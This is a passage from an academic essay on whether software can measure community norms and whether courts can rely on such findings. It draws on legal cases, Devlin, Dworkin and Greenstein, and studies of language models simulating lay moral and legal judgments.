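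The majority held that, besides counting states, the U.S. Supreme Court must exercise "independent judgment" about whether the punishment is excessive. It concluded that juveniles are less mature, more easily influenced and less settled in character than adults, and therefore less blameworthy and probably harder to deter. O'Connor agreed that the justices had to judge for themselves, but thought some 17-year-old murderers were mature enough to deserve death. Scalia objected to the justices using their own judgment at all, arguing that if the standard is society's, judges may only identify it. His position is the closest of the three to the descriptive view, but he still had to choose a denominator. Because the majority relied on both grounds, its opinion doesn't show whether 30 states would have been enough without the justices' own moral view.

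### Stating the choices along with the result

Baum's argument concerns machines that act, and a machine that has to act on society's view needs a single view. A norm report doesn't have to settle on one. Its author can state her choices as part of the finding, as in "by rule A, among group G, there is a norm against Sunday building noise". Or she can report the whole distribution (here, 40 per cent of 600 newcomers and 80 per cent of 400 long-term residents) and leave the user to combine the figures.

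Such a report is purely descriptive. A builder who sees nothing wrong with Sunday drilling and a neighbour who hates it can both accept every row of the town's table, just as Kennedy and Scalia could both accept the appendix. The rows don't contradict one another either. Similarly, Canada is larger than India in area and smaller in population, and there is no further fact about which country is really bigger.

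But this also means the report does not identify a single norm as the community's. A user deciding whether to fine a builder must still choose which row to use, even if the report is made longer.

Reporting the distribution also postpones only one of Baum's three decisions. Someone has already decided whom to ask and what to ask them, and a user can't learn what the town's children think by reweighting the answers of 1,000 adults. The author must also choose which breakdowns to show, such as those by age, income, religion or street. She might let a program find the divisions that best predict people's answers, but it would probably overlook 15 nurses who work on Saturday nights and sleep on Sundays, because they make up only 1.5 per cent of the town. A reader might think that these nurses have more at stake than anyone. Leaving them out wouldn't make any reported figure false, but it could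 affect what the user does with the figures.

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument. In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can state how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. His answer carries some weight when a pollster estimates a percentage from a sample, but little when an investigator has asked everyone and counted 560 objectors,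 because she no longer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Methods that keep disagreement

Language models' answers tend not to show how divided people are. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares the actions that models recommend in everyday situations with the actions that people prefer. When people were about evenly divided, the gap between the two distributions was close to 50 percentage points for many models. This is the largest gap possible in such cases, and it means that a model gave nearly the same answer every time. The gap was much smaller for most models when people largely agreed.

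*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a similar measure. It asks a model about a dilemma once for each human judgment of it, then takes the difference between the model's and the humans' proportions of "acceptable" answers. A model that condemned Sunday drilling 98 times in 100 would differ from the town by 42 percentage points. A judge relying on that model might learn the majority's view without learning that 440 people disagreed.

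Part of the cause may be how developers prepare training data. They often have several people label each item and keep only the majority's label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on such labelling, argues that this silences minority perspectives on subjective matters such as whether a comment is toxic. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that is a minority among the labellers. Whether the majority is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. If she wants to know whether a phrase insults members of that group, they may well know best, which is a reason to give their answers extra weight. If she wants to know what the labellers think, the majority label is incomplete but not mistaken.

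Both papers discuss jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how each labeller would respond and lets the user choose whose responses to combine. With a jury of six newcomers and six long-term residents, the user could expect 2.4 objectors from the first group and 4.8 from the second, a total of 7.2 out of 12, or 60 per cent, as in the table's equal weighting. The user has to decide who should be on the jury, and can see and change the standing each group is given.

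*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before anyone decides how a system should respond. Percentages alone lose this information. If 56 per cent of the town objects to Sunday building and 56 per cent objects to Sunday barbecues, between 12 and 56 per cent could object to both. Keeping individual answers has its own risk. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) investigates whether models that learn to predict individuals are less accurate for people with unusual opinions. If so, the software would misreport dissenters even though everyone had standing in principle.

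Other methods model groups separately and then combine the results. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. A language model picks relevant traits, such as religion or education, and the program forms groups from their combinations. It then generates several perspectives within each group, predicts the answers from each perspective, and averages them. To estimate a group's size, the program multiplies the population shares of its traits. If 30 per cent of a country is over 60 and 20 per cent has a degree, it puts graduates over 60 at 6 per cent, even if few older people there went to university.

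Wu and colleagues combined the groups in three ways: by estimated size, equally, and by a rule that favours smaller groups. Using four models, they compared the results with real survey answers for 28,763 country-question pairs. The table shows the average distance from the real answers for one model, Qwen3-14B, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Distance from survey answers |
|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism (an earlier method) | 0.337 |
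| Groups weighted by estimated size | 0.284 |
| Smaller groups favoured | 0.276 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.276 |

The best version of the method came 8.4 to 26.4 per cent closer to the survey answers than Modular Pluralism did, across all four models and on both the full set of questions and a subset about health and the environment. Equal weighting did best overall, but only by a small margin over the other two rules.

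Wu and colleagues got this result because their predictions were worse for groups with larger weights, so relying less on those groups reduced the error. The result therefore doesn't show that treating groups as equals is fairer. They could measure the error because the surveys had already determined the right answer. In the town, the same three rules would give 56 per cent if the groups were weighted by size, 60 per cent if they were weighted equally and 64 per cent if the smaller group were favoured. The investigator already has everyone's answer, so no further data could show her which figure is the town's view.

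A paper on training chatbots, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), compares five ways of handling disagreement among the people who rate a model's responses. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the trained model's output most (by 0.242 on the paper's scale), followed by averaging the ratings (0.229), majority vote (0.158), random selection (0.146) and requiring full consensus (0.039). Minority ratings therefore contained information useful for making a model less toxic. But developers chose low toxicity as a goal because they think it good, and the experiment doesn't test which method describes the raters most accurately.

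### Which of the choices are moral

The question being asked determines some of the choices. A builder who wants to know what he will read on the message board should count posts, and a candidate for mayor should count voters. If a statute refers to "adult residents", it includes adult newcomers. The investigator doesn't need a moral opinion to make these choices, although whoever wrote the statute may have had one.

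Statistical practice settles other choices. Suppose she could question only 300 newcomers and 300 long-term residents, and 60 per cent of the 600 objected. She would reweight the answers to match the town's real proportions and report 56 per cent. Here 60 per cent is an error because she is trying to estimate the share of all residents who object. In the earlier table it was not an error, because the aim was to give the two groups equal weight. Whether the figure is an error or reflects a decision depends on whether the method is meant to estimate a true value.

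Where there is none and the question leaves several methods open, people usually appeal to fairness. Someone may weight the groups equally so newcomers can't outvote the people who were there first, or exclude newcomers because they haven't yet earned a say. Someone else may insist on a two-thirds majority because breaking the norm will lead to a fine. These are moral reasons. "One person, one vote" also rests on a moral reason, though it is so familiar that it can be mistaken for plain arithmetic.

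Programmers can make such choices without noticing. Code that averages a column of answers gives every row the same weight, whether or not the programmer thought about who is in the rows. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation from moral aggregation, such as combining different values, which is typical of machine ethics. They observe that work on aligning AI with human values often relies on social aggregation only implicitly or indirectly.

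In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum warns that interested parties could manipulate the views that a system finds. A building firm that paid for the town's survey would want to count posts, and an association of long-term residents would want to count only long-term residents. Investigators can guard against this by publishing their rules before they see any answers, as medical researchers do with drug trials. This stops them from choosing a rule for its result, but it doesn't make the rule fair. In Baum's view, people need ethics to tell good manipulations from bad ones.

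Premise (4) concerns only choices that analysts cannot avoid, and an analyst can avoid the moral ones by letting the user specify the group and the rule or by reporting the distribution of answers. The premise is therefore true of a finding such as "56 per cent of adult residents object". It is false of the unqualified statement that the town has a norm against Sunday building, because the answers can't settle that until somebody decides whom to count and how many are enough. If the judge asks only what "the community" thinks of filming mourners, and the county is as divided as this town, a well-designed program would ask her which community she means. A program that applied its default without telling her, and returned a single unqualified answer, would be substituting its builders' choice of community for hers.

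## Community values as a legal standard

Even if a judge knows exactly whom a program counted and how it combined their answers, she may need more than its finding. Contrary to claim (5), she may also have to judge what the norm is worth or what it requires in a new case. Whether she has to judge its worth depends on why the law refers to community values.

### Devlin's ordinary person

In 1957 a British government committee recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be a crime, because private morality was not the law's business. The English judge Patrick Devlin attacked this reasoning in a 1959 lecture, which he reprinted in The Enforcement of Morals (1965). He argued that a shared morality helps hold a society together, as a government does, so a society may use the criminal law to protect its morality, just as it punishes treason.

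Devlin looked to the ordinary person, whom he also called the man in the jury box, to find out what that morality was. A view belonged to the shared morality if twelve people chosen at random could be expected to agree on it after discussion. Most people had to find a practice intolerable, not just dislike it, and indignation and disgust were signs of this. They didn't need to give reasons, since the ordinary person's judgment "may be largely a matter of feeling".

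Much of Devlin's test could be used to design a survey, because it specifies whom to ask, how strongly they must feel and how many must agree. The threshold is high. If 87 per cent of a county finds filming mourners intolerable, the chance that twelve randomly chosen residents all do is 0.87¹², or about 19 per cent. The norm would usually fail the test unless discussion persuaded the others.

Devlin did not think lawmakers should act on every such finding. He thought they also had to weigh freedom and privacy, and remember that the limits of tolerance shift. But they did not have to ask whether the community's morality was sound, because on his theory even a mistaken morality could hold a society together. H.L.A. Hart replied in Law, Liberty, and Morality (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when their members' moral views change. Without that evidence, it is much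 harder to justify imprisoning someone because the community feels strongly about their conduct.

### Dworkin's filters

Ronald Dworkin gave a different reply in "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (1966). He agreed that the community's morality counts, but thought Devlin had misidentified it. In what Dworkin called the anthropological sense, a group's moral position is whatever attitudes its members have about how people should behave. In a stricter sense, a person has a moral position only if he can give some reason for it, and Dworkin excluded four kinds of reason. Residents who object to the graveside video might offer any of them:

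- **Prejudice.** She objects because the man with the camera belongs to an ethnic group that she considers inferior.
- **Mere disgust.** The video makes him feel sick, but he can't say what is wrong with it.
- **Factual error.** She blames the video for a death that happened a week before anyone filmed it.
- **Parroting.** He objects only because everyone knows that such filming is wrong.

Dworkin also expected people to be consistent. A resident who says nobody should film strangers without permission, but enjoys posting videos of strangers falling over, probably has some other reason for objecting.

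These exclusions could turn a majority into a minority. Suppose 870 of 1,000 residents object to the video, but 60 do so out of prejudice, 150 out of disgust alone, 40 because of an obvious factual error and 220 because everyone else does. That leaves 400 people, or 40 per cent of the county, with a moral position against it.

Because a lawmaker can't question every citizen, Dworkin expected him to sift public arguments, such as editorials and speeches. Software might do some of this work. Parroting would be the easiest to detect, since a program can recognise an argument that cites only other people's opinions. But removing those arguments would also remove many of the people who sustain a social norm, because on Bicchieri's account they conform partly because others do and expect it of them. Dworkin was looking for a community's convictions, which a correct report of its norms could describe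 poorly.

A program could check the resident's factual claims against records, and an interviewer could then correct any errors and ask whether she still objects. Disgust is harder to identify because people may invent reasons for it. In interviews conducted around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who slept together once, secretly and without harm. Many students still condemned the pair after the interviewer showed that none of their reasons fitted the story. Interviewers could run a similar test for the graveside video by telling residents that the family had agreed to the filming and seeing who changed their mind.

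Such tests require psychology rather than ethics, but whether disgust *ought* to be disregarded is a moral question on which people disagree. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), Leon Kass argued that revulsion can express wisdom that people cannot put into words. A program can apply Dworkin's rule without settling that dispute, but whoever installs the rule takes a side in it.

Screening out prejudice is the hardest step to automate. Dworkin described prejudice as judging people by considerations that our conventions exclude, above all by race or some other trait they can't help having. A program that applied this definition literally would look up the local conventions. In a town where nearly everyone believed in a racial hierarchy, those conventions would not exclude racial reasons, so the program would count the attitudes it was meant to remove. Somebody would have to decide that the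 town's conventions were wrong. Checking consistency can raise the same difficulty. A program can collect the differences a resident sees between a burial and a wedding, but not all of them will be good reasons for treating the two differently.

A judge who followed Devlin could therefore decide a case knowing little more than what attitudes the community holds. One who followed Dworkin could delegate much of the sorting of those attitudes, but only after someone had made a moral judgment about which ones deserve to count.

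### Judges in the conversation

Greenstein gives community values a larger role than either of them. On his theory, these values constitute the law rather than merely guiding or limiting it. Tort law, for example, exists because people care about compensating innocent victims and about holding people liable for harm they cause or for conduct that deserves blame. People work out what those values mean and how they apply through a conversation that may last centuries. An interpretation of the law is "apt" if it furthers at least one of the relevant values, and correct if the community also widely accepts it as the best one. Greenstein presents this as a thought experiment and offers no data for it.

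The theory explains why some cases are hard. Merely planning to kill an enemy is not attempted murder, because neither people who want wrongdoers to get what they deserve nor people who want to deter crime see much point in punishing thoughts. Shooting him is also an easy case. The case is hard if the police arrest the would-be killer on his way to the house, because the same values then support both convicting and acquitting him. He has bought a gun for a wicked purpose, but he could still turn back, and there is reason to encourage that. Greenstein concludes that if the community has not settled on an answer, there is no correct one for now.

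This theory seems the most favourable to software, since it makes the correctness of a legal interpretation a social fact. But Greenstein is unclear about whose acceptance matters. He usually refers to the whole community, though at one point he refers to "those who grapple with important questions in the relevant field of law". A survey of lawyers could give a different answer from a survey of residents.

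Greenstein also accepts the theory's uncomfortable consequence that inconsistent interpretations can each be correct in their own time. His example is *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that upheld racial segregation. A critic in 1896 could argue that the ruling was wrong, but only later acceptance of her argument would make her right. Dworkin would have asked how much of the support for segregation was prejudice.

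According to Greenstein, community values emerge from a conversation that judges and other officials routinely carry on and that members of the public often join. A judge who announces that the county regards filming mourners as indecent therefore influences the opinion she describes. A published survey can also influence the opinion it describes, but a judge can punish people who act on a different view.

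An investigator could still have accurately measured what residents thought on the day before the ruling, because the ruling can't change what they thought then. But if residents had not settled on a view, the judge has no consensus to report, and her decision may help to create one. She can't excuse the decision by saying that she only described the community, so she has to consider whether the norm she is encouraging is a good one.

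Greenstein uses episodes such as *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793) to show that even the highest court can't make an interpretation correct just by announcing it. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a citizen of one state could sue another state in federal court, and a constitutional amendment soon overturned the ruling.

### Obscenity and the search data

American obscenity law comes closer than most doctrines to asking for a bare social fact. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish the sale of sexual material that meets all three of these conditions:

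- The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct, which state law must define, in a patently offensive way.
- The work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court called the first two conditions essentially questions of fact and did not require a single national answer to them. It later partly settled whom to count, holding in *Pinkus v. United States* (1978) that the community includes easily shocked adults but not children.

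Jurors usually judge community standards from their own knowledge of the area. In a 2008 case in Pensacola, Florida, the lawyer Lawrence Walters defended the operator of a pornographic website. He planned to show the jury figures from Google Trends, a public tool that compares how often people in a region search for different terms. Residents of Pensacola were more likely to search for "orgy" than for "apple pie" or "watermelon". Walters argued that people's private searches are better evidence of their standards than what they say in public. The prosecutor, Russ Edgar, replied that how often people do something doesn't necessarily show what their standards and values are.

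Edgar's objection is sound but incomplete. The figures show only a regularity in searches, which a small number of enthusiasts could produce. They also don't show why people searched. Someone can look for pornography and sincerely think that nobody should sell it, just as the Moldovans in the earlier example use the swimming pool in a way they condemn.

But Walters had identified a weakness in the usual evidence. Jurors who discuss pornography in front of eleven strangers may exaggerate how shocked they are, and may believe that their neighbours are more easily shocked than they are. Search data could reveal such pluralistic ignorance but could not measure it. A confidential survey would be better evidence than either, because residents could say whether they find such material offensive and whether they think others do.

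The third condition limits what such evidence can achieve. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that a work's value does not vary with how many local people accept it, and that jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it. A norm report could therefore answer much of the first two questions but could not settle the third, because a novel with serious literary merit is not obscene even if it disgusts the whole county. In *Roper v. Simmons*, the justices also combined a count with their own judgment.

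### What people call reasonable

In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. As Arbel recounts, this figure first appeared in an 1837 English case as a man of ordinary prudence, and early courts looked to what the community expected. Judges later moved away from custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Even a perfect report of what tug owners did and expected of one another would not have decided the case.

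When ordinary people judge what is reasonable, they seem to combine what is usual with what is desirable. In "How People Judge What Is Reasonable" (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked people to estimate the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things. The reasonable amount generally fell between the other two. For example, if residents thought that photographers stand 20 metres from a burial on average, and that 60 metres would be ideal, they might call 35 metres reasonable.

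A program that reported only the average would misrepresent what people mean by "reasonable". This is consistent with the descriptive view, since an investigator can ask residents directly what distance is reasonable.

*What's the matter with 'reasonable'?* used machine learning to classify how laypeople use the word "reasonable" in a large collection of text, and found that most uses were evaluative. It presents this as evidence for accounts on which reasonableness is an ideal, and against accounts that make it wholly or partly descriptive. But the finding is compatible with Tobia's, because a word can express approval even if its correct use depends on what is common, as is often the case with "polite".

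In four experiments on negligence, Jaeger (2021) found that participants' judgments consistently depended on how other people behaved, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. This differs from both Hand's view of custom and the economic view that people should take a precaution when it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. In *How to make a reasonable person*, participants built a reasonable person by starting from the defendant and keeping the attributes they considered normal, which suggests that people don't simply picture an average citizen. If so, no single profile of the reasonable person could apply to every defendant.

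### Models in place of the public

Arbel tested whether language models reproduce such judgments. A model reached through a programming interface retains nothing from earlier sessions, so he treated each new session as a separate experimental subject. This let him assign sessions at random to different versions of a story without the model comparing them and adjusting its answers. In each session of the main condition, he had the model play a person with a detailed biography, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democratic and owns her home. He looked mainly at whether a change in the story moved the models' judgments in the same direction as people's.

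For one of Jaeger's experiments, Arbel used seven models and 99 biographies. The stories described accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution, and they differed in how many people take it (10 or 90 per cent) and whether it was worth its cost. For a study of consent by Roseanna Sommers, he used eight models and 202 biographies. In this study's story, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. A shop assistant lies either about the product, saying that a camera is a bicycle, or about the points.

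| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in negligence when 90 rather than 10 per cent take the precaution (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Increase in negligence when the precaution is worth its cost (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| Importance of the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance of the lie about the points (1 to 7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent despite the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
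| Consent despite the lie about the points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |

Every effect has the same direction in the models as in people. The models' judgments, like people's, depended more on common practice than on cost. The models also reproduced the odd result of Sommers's study, in which people think that the lie about the points matters more to the customer but leaves more of his consent intact. Legal doctrine would suggest the reverse, so the models weren't just repeating doctrine.

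The sizes of the effects match much less well. For people, the effect of common practice was about 4.5 times as large as that of cost, but for the models it was only 2.2 times as large. The effect of cost on people was too small to distinguish from chance, while the models clearly responded to it. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned the economic doctrine from legal texts, or that the human experiment was too small to detect a real effect. The second explanation seems less likely because none of Jaeger's four experiments found an effect of cost. The biographies brought the models closer to people on cost but moved them further away on common practice.

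The consent ratings would matter most to a court. On average, people leaned towards saying that the customer consented when the lie was about the points, and that he didn't when it was about the product. The models' average ratings were far below the scale's midpoint of 4 in both cases, indicating no consent. Although the models reproduced the direction of the effect, a judge who asked them whether the customer had consented would get the wrong answer about the public's view when the lie was about the points. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent.

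Arbel's last test concerned a consumer who was told there would be no fee, although the fine print allowed a charge of $2.99 per payment. Laypeople thought a court would probably enforce the charge, were less sure the consumer had agreed to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models also rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin had asked people with legal training the same questions, so Arbel could compare the models with both groups. Five of the eight models were closer to laypeople, but that split could easily be due to chance. On fairness, the models' answers tended to be closer to the lawyers'.

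All three human studies had already been published, so the models may have learned about the results during training. A model could recognise a published story even though random assignment limited each session to one version of it. Tests on unpublished studies would rule this out. For now, Arbel's results suggest that a model can help a judge notice which considerations matter to the public. They give her little reason to rely on the model's estimate of how many people would take one side, and simulated respondents have shown the same weakness elsewhere.

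### Judges who consult chatbots

Some judges have already used language models to investigate what words ordinarily mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether an insurer had to defend a man who had installed a trampoline in the ground. The answer depended partly on whether this was "landscaping". The court decided the case on another basis, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to propose that judges consider consulting models on such questions. He argued that models learn from ordinary language, take account of context and are easy for anyone to use. He also argued that a judge who records her queries has less room for manipulation than one who picks a dictionary.

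Newsom consulted models again that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. A longer sentence applied if the robber had "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked three models several times what the phrase meant, and the definitions they produced consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. These definitions matched the dictionaries and his own intuition.

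In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the local appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed a conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car. Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, had asked ChatGPT whether this would harm a dog, and he treated its firm yes as some evidence that the danger is common knowledge. The inference is weak, because ChatGPT can give an equally firm answer about facts that hardly anybody knows. It would have been better to ask how many people know about the danger, though he would still have needed some reason to trust the estimate.

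Judges also use language models for tasks unrelated to community opinion. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, describes how the English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in his judgment. Birss said he already knew what the answer should be, so he could check it himself. A judge who asks a model what the public thinks usually can't check the answer this way.

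### Whether an accurate answer is enough

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, doubt that models are accurate, but in their main objection they assume for the sake of argument that a model can match public opinion closely. At a Supreme Court hearing in December 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts wondered aloud whether the best way to find a statute's natural meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen ask why a court should poll people only about a statute's meaning. If a sign says "No vehicles in the park" and a girl rides her bicycle in, the court could ask the 100 people whether she broke the rule.

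They answer that this would replace the judge's decision with the combined opinions of the people polled, including their prejudices. The American constitution makes judges responsible for deciding cases, so a judge who handed a case to a poll would be neglecting her duty. The poll would keep her own bias out of the result, but so would a coin toss. The argument applies to real polls as much as simulated ones, so improving the model would not remove the objection.

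Pruss and Allen also deny that ordinary meaning is a fact that only needs to be measured. Judges who rely on it usually say they want to know how a *reasonable* reader would understand the text, and deciding what is reasonable involves values. A survey of actual readers can't show whether they read reasonably. A model also can't settle how much context to include in the question, and that choice may determine the answer. In one project that Pruss and Allen discuss, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several prompts about which objects count as vehicles and settled on one whose answers resembled those in an earlier survey. This shows that a model can reproduce known answers, but judges most need help when nobody has done a survey.

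Defenders reply that they never proposed to let a model decide. Newsom insisted that judges should not apply a model's definition mechanically, and Arbel compares the models to a dictionary, which informs a judge without binding her. Arbel adds that judges already make claims about what ordinary people think, usually without evidence. A judge who relies on her intuition can present her own view as everybody's, but once public opinion has been measured, she has to explain why she departs from it.

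This is a good answer to the charge that judges would abandon their duty, at least when a judge treats the output as one piece of evidence. But in practice, she may struggle to separate the question of meaning from the decision. Once the models' output indicated that physical restraint requires tangible force, there was little left to decide about a robber who never touched the cashier. Pruss and Allen accept that judges will use models as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, and object to asking a model whether a particular parent with a pushchair broke the rule, but a sufficiently detailed definition will answer that question too.

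The jury is a harder case for Pruss and Allen. Courts already let twelve laypeople decide whether a driver was negligent or a film obscene, and few people think this makes the verdict illegitimate. Pruss and Allen could reply that jurors hear the evidence, listen to both sides, argue with one another and take responsibility for the result. Neither poll respondents nor a model that predicts their answers does any of this. Avery raises the broader possibility that law made by an artificial system would lack authority even if it matched human reasoning perfectly. Patients may not care whether a person or a machine performed a successful operation, but law's authority may depend on people having deliberated about it. He treats this as an open question.

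The objection is weakest when the legal standard refers to public opinion. If a statute adjusts a fine for inflation, a judge who looks up the official inflation rate is applying the statute, not letting statisticians decide the case. Similarly, if the legislature wrote "offends community standards" to mean whatever most residents find offensive, a judge who consults an accurate survey is following the legislature's instructions. Claim (5) is then correct about the meaning of the statute, since the judge doesn't need to decide whether the residents are right to be offended.

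She may still have to decide whether the state can fairly punish someone under such a statute. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), a case that Greenstein discusses, the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy law partly because it gave people too little notice of what it prohibited. The man who filmed the mourners could not have read a survey that the court commissioned after his arrest. He had fair warning if any resident could have told him about the norm, but if discovering it took a program and two years of message-board posts, that would be a reason to acquit him even if the program's report was accurate.

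## Applying a norm to a new case

Suppose the judge decides that the man who filmed the mourners had fair warning, and convicts him. The next defendant is a nurse who was walking past a stranger's burial when a mourner had a seizure. She called an ambulance, then filmed him so that the crew could see how the seizure began. Her video also shows people weeping at the graveside. The norm report states that most residents object to filming mourners, but it doesn't mention nurses or seizures, so somebody has to judge what the norm requires in her case. According to claim (5), the judge needs only the report and doesn't have to make that judgment. The remaining possibility is that a computer could make it.

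### One added detail

*Social Chemistry*'s workers started from a situation and wrote the rules it brought to mind. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, worked in the opposite direction. They gave American crowd workers a setting and a behaviour, and asked in what circumstances people would expect the behaviour, find it acceptable or find it unexpected. The resulting collection contains 155,000 norms, each with an average of 2.6 circumstances attached. Some of their examples show how a single detail can reverse a verdict:

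| Behaviour | Acceptable for | Not acceptable for |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking coffee in a café | A customer | A barista on duty |
| Dancing in a hospital waiting room | A young child | An adult visiting a dying relative |
| Yelling with clenched fists | A passenger on a roller coaster | Most people elsewhere |
| Asking about someone's sex life | A doctor at a routine check-up | Most other people |

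Delphi, the system that labelled late-night mowing rude, had labelled the last two behaviours inappropriate because it defaulted to an ordinary setting. An emergency can also reverse a verdict, as it probably does for the nurse. A further detail, such as her later posting the video as a joke, can reverse it again.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, which means new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him.

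A norm's exceptions are harder to write down because the effect of one detail can depend on another. Ziems and colleagues point out that people may typically drink soda while working, and that a waiter may drink soda, but that a waiter may not drink soda while working. Testing the two details separately would miss this exception, and testing details in combination quickly becomes impractical. The collection has an average of 5.5 roles per setting, 578 personal attributes and 404 features of the surroundings. Choosing one of each gives about 1.3 million situations for a single behaviour in a single setting.

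Most of those details make no difference, and the list is also incomplete. Workers could pick circumstances from menus or type their own, and they found the exact one they wanted in a menu only 69 per cent of the time. For circumstances about what else the person was doing, they had to type their own in 59 per cent of cases. A lawmaker could finish the list by adding "unless there is a good reason", but this would leave the decision to whoever applies the rule.

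People apply norms without a complete list of exceptions, so a computer's lack of one doesn't show that it can't apply them. When other workers checked a sample of the collection, they judged only 55 per cent of the human entries fully correct. They scored a version of GPT-3 at 61 per cent when it supplied the circumstances itself, though its suggestions were more conventional. The workers disagreed partly because they knew different things. One knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, while another marked this as unexpected.

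The collection also mixes norms with regularities, because workers could call a behaviour "expected" if duty required it or if it was very likely. A judge who used the collection would need to know which the workers meant.

### What the norm is for

When there is no exception to look up, a person can ask what the norm is for. As Davis recounts, H.L.A. Hart distinguished a rule's core, where its meaning is settled, from its penumbra, where a judge must consult social purposes to decide. If residents object to filming because it turns grief into entertainment, the nurse did nothing they would mind. If they think a family should control who sees them grieve, she may have been right to film but wrong to keep the video.

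Hart said that these purposes need not be moral and that even "the most evil aims" could guide a decision in the penumbra. Someone who finds a segregationist norm repugnant can still say what it requires on a new kind of train. Raz calls this kind of statement detached. But Davis suspects that evil aims would be as hard for a computer to assess as good ones.

An investigator may be able to identify the rule's purpose by asking residents why they object and how they would judge a few contrasting cases. But residents may support the same rule for different purposes, which imply different judgments about the nurse. A survey could record this conflict without resolving it. The judge would then have to choose a purpose, and in a criminal case she could hardly do so without asking which one justifies punishment.

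### Building a verdict from descriptions

A designer might try to avoid such judgments by breaking a norm into factual conditions. The program would check whether a video shows a mourner's face, whether a stranger filmed it and whether anyone posted it publicly. If all three were true, it would report a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as people who are asked directly whether a norm was violated.

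They invented rules for four settings: clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each rule prohibited anything with at least one of three features. For dogs, as the University of Toronto explains in its account of the study, the features were being large, badly groomed or aggressive. Each setting had 2,000 pictures or pieces of text, and 20 crowd workers labelled each item in each of two conditions:

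- **Descriptive.** Workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted the item as a violation if a worker had found any of the three.
- **Normative.** Workers saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive method produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should agree because the rule depends only on the features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was too large to attribute to chance for 37.8 per cent of all the meals, and for 63.3 per cent of those whose features the workers disagreed about.

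Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference. It remained when they told the descriptive group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office. In smaller checks, they found no significant effect from asking workers for their verdict before or after the features, or from asking whether the rule was followed or broken.

The researchers suggest that workers gave the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Simple decision theory shows how this could happen. If wrongly finding a violation is *c* times as bad as wrongly missing one, a worker should find a violation only when its probability exceeds

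c / (1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly finding a violation is three times as bad as missing one, the threshold is 75 per cent. A worker who is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as large would therefore tick "large" when describing it, but wouldn't say that it had broken the rule. This also fits the finding that workers in the normative condition reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

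The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. The models were small by today's standards, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because if it learned the descriptive labels more faithfully, it would also reproduce more of their harshness.

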